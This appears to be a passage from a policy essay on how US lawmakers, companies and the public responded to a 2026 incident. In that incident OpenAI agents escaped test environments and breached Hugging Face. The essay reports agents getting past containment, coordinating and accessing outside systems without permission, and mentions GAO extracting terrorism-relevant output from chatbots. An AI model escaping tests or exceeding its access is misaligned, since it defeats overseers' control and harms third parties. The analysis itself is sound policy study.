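| Repairs to test environments | No | The companies that ran the tests | No, a company can relax its own controls |
| A lawsuit against OpenAI | The suit is new, the law behind it is older | The group that sued | Only if a court grants an injunction |
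| Standards for reporting incidents | Partly, since a law of 2015 already protects firms that share cyber threats | The White House task force on AI | Not so far |
| Pauses in training | No | OpenAI | No |
| Outside evaluators working inside companies | Outside testing is older, the pledges date from September 2026 | Company leaders, as part of a wider case for a slower pace | No |
| State laws | Yes, in Illinois by only a few days | Nobody when they passed | Yes, the developers they cover |
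| The White House accord | No | News reports, more than the president | No |
| The US–China incident channel | No | Both governments, in that incidents are its subject | It commits them to little beyond talking |
| Calls to slow development | Yes, by several years | Campaigners and some company leaders | No |

Only the state laws legally bind a whole group of companies, and they all predate the Hugging Face attack. California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. A historian counting new AI laws in 2026 could easily mistake the Illinois law for a response to the attack.

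Repairing the tests is the narrowest response and is worth doing, but it may fix less than a repair usually does. *Will there be warning shots?* compares AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven spacecraft that later set out to land on the Moon did so. The essay argues that nobody can trace an AI model's behaviour to a part in this way, so companies retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. On this view, OpenAI can strengthen the barriers around its agents but can't remove whatever led them to get past them.

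The pauses were a bigger sacrifice for the companies. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in late September it suspended training of its most capable models after further trouble with its agents. Hubinger and Shah had predicted something like this in their replies to Soares. But OpenAI can end its pauses whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough, and its competitors don't have to pause at all.

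Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went somewhat further in September, when he called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This access would cover more than escapes from tests, because evaluators who see a company's daily work may notice dangers that nobody thought to test for. It still depends on the company continuing to let them in.

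President Trump told a technology conference in mid-September that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax". About two weeks later, he signed an accord with the heads of six leading AI companies. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies mostly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but does not rule out regulation. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* adds that the accord states no consequences for companies that choose not to comply.

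The accord is broad on paper, since an auditor could investigate any danger. It is too early to tell whether it will become a basis for legislation, as voluntary codes sometimes do, or reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Of the responses, this is the closest to Mindermann's hope that people would learn from a failure to coordinate, because two rivals agreed to talk before either had suffered a serious incident. However, the lesson came from AI and was applied to AI, so it is not evidence about whether people apply lessons to unrelated dangers.

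### Congress from September to December

Senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, drew the broadest lesson. He used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry into the attack (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hawley reasoned from a small event to a far worse one of the same kind, which flood-plain residents seldom did.

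*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley called a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. Hawley suggested that developers should be liable for the damage their systems cause, which he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing laws might already offer some ways to hold developers responsible.

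Hawley's concern spread more widely than his reform. Liability works well for the Hugging Face attack, where the victim and the culprit are both known and solvent, but poorly for an existential catastrophe, which would leave nobody to sue. The threat of smaller claims could still reduce that risk indirectly by making companies more careful, but a company that would owe nothing for the worst outcome has too little reason to guard against it.

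The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", but accepts that the breach was serious. Even if the group won everything it asked for, the order would do little more than prohibit the kind of breach that had just happened.

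Broader legislation stalled in Congress. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and reported that Trump opposed regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Senators at the hearing also disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

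Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That finding is hard to interpret because voters angry about a nearby data centre's noise and electricity use may have no opinion about escaped agents.

The incoming majority soon began to argue about committees. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring the work on AI together, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, and said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything". Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee because AI affects so many areas. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders in the House lobbied against a select panel there, to protect their own committees'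 jurisdiction. The dispute affects what a legislature can learn from an incident, because the commerce and homeland security committees will each see only part of it. Departments within the large airlines similarly kept information about accidents to themselves.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought taking AI away from committees like his made no sense. He also said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

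In November Trump's AI task force discussed standards under which developers would report safety incidents. It also looked for ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble. IBTimes UK reports that the administration had announced no mandatory rule, and that the 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to lapse in early December. A reporting rule would be narrow but unusually useful, because it would give investigators several incidents to compare. Comparing cases helped both the students with the tumour puzzle and the smaller airlines.

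GAO covertly tested four chatbots and, within 12 hours, got each to produce information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, planned hearings in the new Congress. OpenAI responded that GAO had tested an older model. By December, members of Congress were also pressing for tighter export controls after allegations that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China.

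These dangers need different rules. Better chatbot filters would help against a terrorist but would not keep an agent inside its test environment, and export controls would do neither. In September 2026, an advocate for a law on loss of control had the only vivid example, but by December she was competing with people who had vivid examples of other dangers.

### What the polls show

Americans were already worried about AI before the attack. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. That was roughly the same share as in August 2025, before any of the breakouts, which suggests that the incidents did not change many people's minds about this danger.

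In an earlier poll that asked a vaguer question, 39% of adults said in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The September survey of 1,277 people had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August survey was about the same size, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The change is also a poor measure of the attack's effect, because the attack had already become public in July.

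Support for doing something was high:

- 55% thought slowing AI would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll.
- 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, in the same poll.
- 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, in an AP-NORC survey that Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes.
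- 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll.

Two other polls had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but would rather slow development than stop it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority would require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks.

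In October, more voters saw AI as a threat to American workers (84%) than to humankind (62%). A politician could satisfy these voters with a law on jobs that did nothing to reduce existential risk.

Polls are also weak evidence of how much people will give up for a policy, or whether they will remember it when they vote. But they make it unlikely that Congress failed to act in September because the public was calm. The obstacles were a president opposed to regulation, an election seven weeks away, and fear of China.

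### Eight conditions for a useful warning

A 2026 post on LessWrong gives eight conditions that an event must meet to produce an effective response. Its writers want an immediate halt to developing more powerful general AI, and they count a warning as successful only if it leads to action against superintelligence. The post grades several imagined events as passing, failing or uncertain on the first seven conditions, but leaves the eighth ungraded because that condition depends mostly on how well advocates have prepared.

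The post does not grade the Hugging Face attack, so the judgements in the last column are not its own.

| Condition | What it requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to expect | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to prevent the worst | Probably met, though nobody knows when it will be too late |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak: no deaths, no critical data lost and no service that the public would miss |
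| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to feel that something has changed | Mixed: the attack was quick, but the details came out over weeks |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change | Mixed: models had tried to escape in tests before, but hardly anyone expected 700 agents to cooperate |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | Met: OpenAI itself said so |
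| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development, not towards more of it | Mixed: more calls to slow down, but also calls for better AI defences |
| Response available | A policy is ready, with well-placed people to argue for it | Partly met: proposals for audits and liability existed, but no bill had the votes |

The Hugging Face breach is weakest as a warning because people barely felt its effects. The post usefully compares two cyberattacks that didn't involve AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack left little impression outside the security profession. In 2021 hackers reached only the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but the company stopped pumping and drivers queued for petrol. The second attack is far better known, although it was technically less impressive. The Hugging Face breach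 affected ordinary life even less than the Ukrainian blackout did.

The company's reaction shows how backlash can fail. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero and, as Exame reports, recommended open models as part of the answer to the industry's risks. Wolf had a practical reason to agree about open models. When his team tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, and the team had to use an open model that it could adapt. Wolf conceded that what makes open models useful to defenders can also help attackers.

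Hugging Face drew a reasonable lesson from the same facts, and the lesson also suits a company whose business is open models. The victim of an incident is unusually credible in disputes over what the incident means, and Hugging Face used that credibility to ask for wider access to AI.

The eight conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a test that an event must pass in full. An event with an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition would meet all eight only 17% of the time (0.8^8). But the conditions tend to occur together, since a visceral event is often also sudden, so the true figure would be higher. Some conditions also look unnecessary. Astronomers predicted comet Shoemaker-Levy 9's collision with Jupiter more than a year ahead, so surprise cannot explain why it led to reform.

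The condition about backlash also depends on which reforms one wants. Someone who thinks secure testing and independent audits would be enough can count a warning as successful even if the public remains keen on AI.

Another EA Forum post, *preparing for a warning shot*, explains that incidents matter even when they persuade few people of the worst case, because advocates can ask legislators to respond to a failure that has already happened. That argument works well when the Hugging Face incident is used to support rules on testing and reporting, but the case for a pause on superintelligence would still rest mostly on prediction.

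### A pandemic that someone made with AI

The LessWrong post first considers a pandemic that a person causes with an AI system's help. This would be by far the most harmful of the post's main examples, and it would easily meet the conditions of being visceral, sudden and unexpected. The post also describes it as plausible, because AI systems have already widened the range of people who could do dangerous work on pathogens, and safeguards against such use are imperfect.

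It is less certain that a disaster would leave people time to act on its warning. A severe pandemic could leave governments with no capacity for anything else while AI companies, whose work is mostly on computers, carried on nearly as before.

According to the post, the worst problem is likely to be attribution. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, or even where the 1918 influenza began. To link a pandemic to AI, investigators would have to show that a person made the pathogen and that an AI system gave that person important help. The pathogen might carry no sign of either. The company that ran the system could search its records, but it might not have kept them or might prefer to keep quiet. The culprit could also have spread the work over several accounts and models, or used a model that nobody monitors.

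Even a proven link might not turn people against AI. Doctors would probably use AI to develop treatments, and companies would offer it to track outbreaks and screen synthetic DNA orders. Governments might conclude they needed better pandemic defences and more AI to run them.

*Will there be warning shots?* reaches the same conclusion and adds two arguments an AI company might use. The company might say that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, so its own researchers must hurry. Or, if the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the company might say that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

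This is an unusual case of Beckstead's claim, because the event is both a pandemic and a failure to control what AI systems do for people. Everyone would see the pandemic, but the AI system's part would emerge only from an inquiry months later, if at all. The tumour experiments suggest that the pandemic would guide the response. A reform confined to pandemics would be a sensible reaction to the illness, but it would leave the more general danger from AI in place or make it worse.

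That outcome isn't inevitable. Anthropic detected and announced the misuse in the hacking operation of 2025, and a company might do the same after a pandemic. A rule requiring AI companies to keep the relevant records for some years would also help. Legislators would have to pass it beforehand, because nobody can recover deleted records.

Military uses of AI are unlikely to provoke a backlash because they work. The post cites Ukraine's General Staff, which credits robots with reducing casualties among its soldiers by up to 30%. A public that sees machines lost instead of soldiers will probably want its own army to buy them.

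### Whether leaders need a disaster at all

David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, wrote "Warning Shots: A Theory" after the Hugging Face attack. It argues that governments may act on AI without a warning shot. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He is optimistic only that people can understand the danger in time.

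He bases his view partly on having seen concern grow steadily over more than fifteen years of work on the problem, and very fast since the start of 2026. He also thinks lost jobs could turn people against AI even if no system ever escapes. He thinks most people are inattentive rather than indifferent, so a fairly harmless event like the Hugging Face attack can help by getting their attention.

He thinks people who expect governments to wait for a disaster before regulating AI are comparing it with the wrong things, such as aviation and chemicals. Politicians who delayed rules on those industries were not risking their own lives, so they could wait for a disaster before acting. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and there might be no smaller one first. Leaders who understood this, he argues, would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power.

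His precedent is nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive an atomic bomb would be before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they disagreed over the details.

The precedent supports only half of the theory. Leaders did take an unseen danger seriously, but the American government responded by building the bomb first. Serious talks on disarmament came only after Hiroshima, and they failed. Leaders in Washington and Moscow then lived for decades within range of each other's missiles, and by the mid-1980s the world had some 70,000 nuclear warheads. Fear for their own lives seems to have helped keep them from using the weapons. That restraint would be harder with AI, because a missile is useful to its owner while it sits in a silo, but an AI system earns money only when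 it runs.

A reader who replied to Krueger objected that people form such beliefs in response to visceral events, rather than by working out what is in their interest. In the reader's view, people learn poorly from history and even worse from abstract predictions.

Krueger's claim is about leaders who realise they are in danger, and in 2026 many did not believe they were. Trump thought the risk was a hoax, and Delangue thought it was close to zero. But Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade above 10%, and Amodei has said there is a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Because well-informed people disagree this much, a leader who would rather not act can find one who sees no need to.

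Some evidence supports Krueger's view. Hawley and Cruz both spoke seriously about the largest risks after an incident that killed nobody, even though they are Republicans and their president opposed regulation. This evidence is weak because neither has yet had to vote on a costly bill, but their response would be surprising if politicians ignored everything short of mass death.

Krueger and the LessWrong post agree that governments should act now and that hoping for a catastrophe is a bad plan, but they disagree about whether people will listen. Krueger's critic took a position between them, that a warning must be visceral but need not be real, and recommended detailed scenarios, films and even a video game. The hurricane experiments lend this some support, since a vivid reminder of what could have happened was enough to undo people's complacency, but the participants already believed that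 hurricanes were real.
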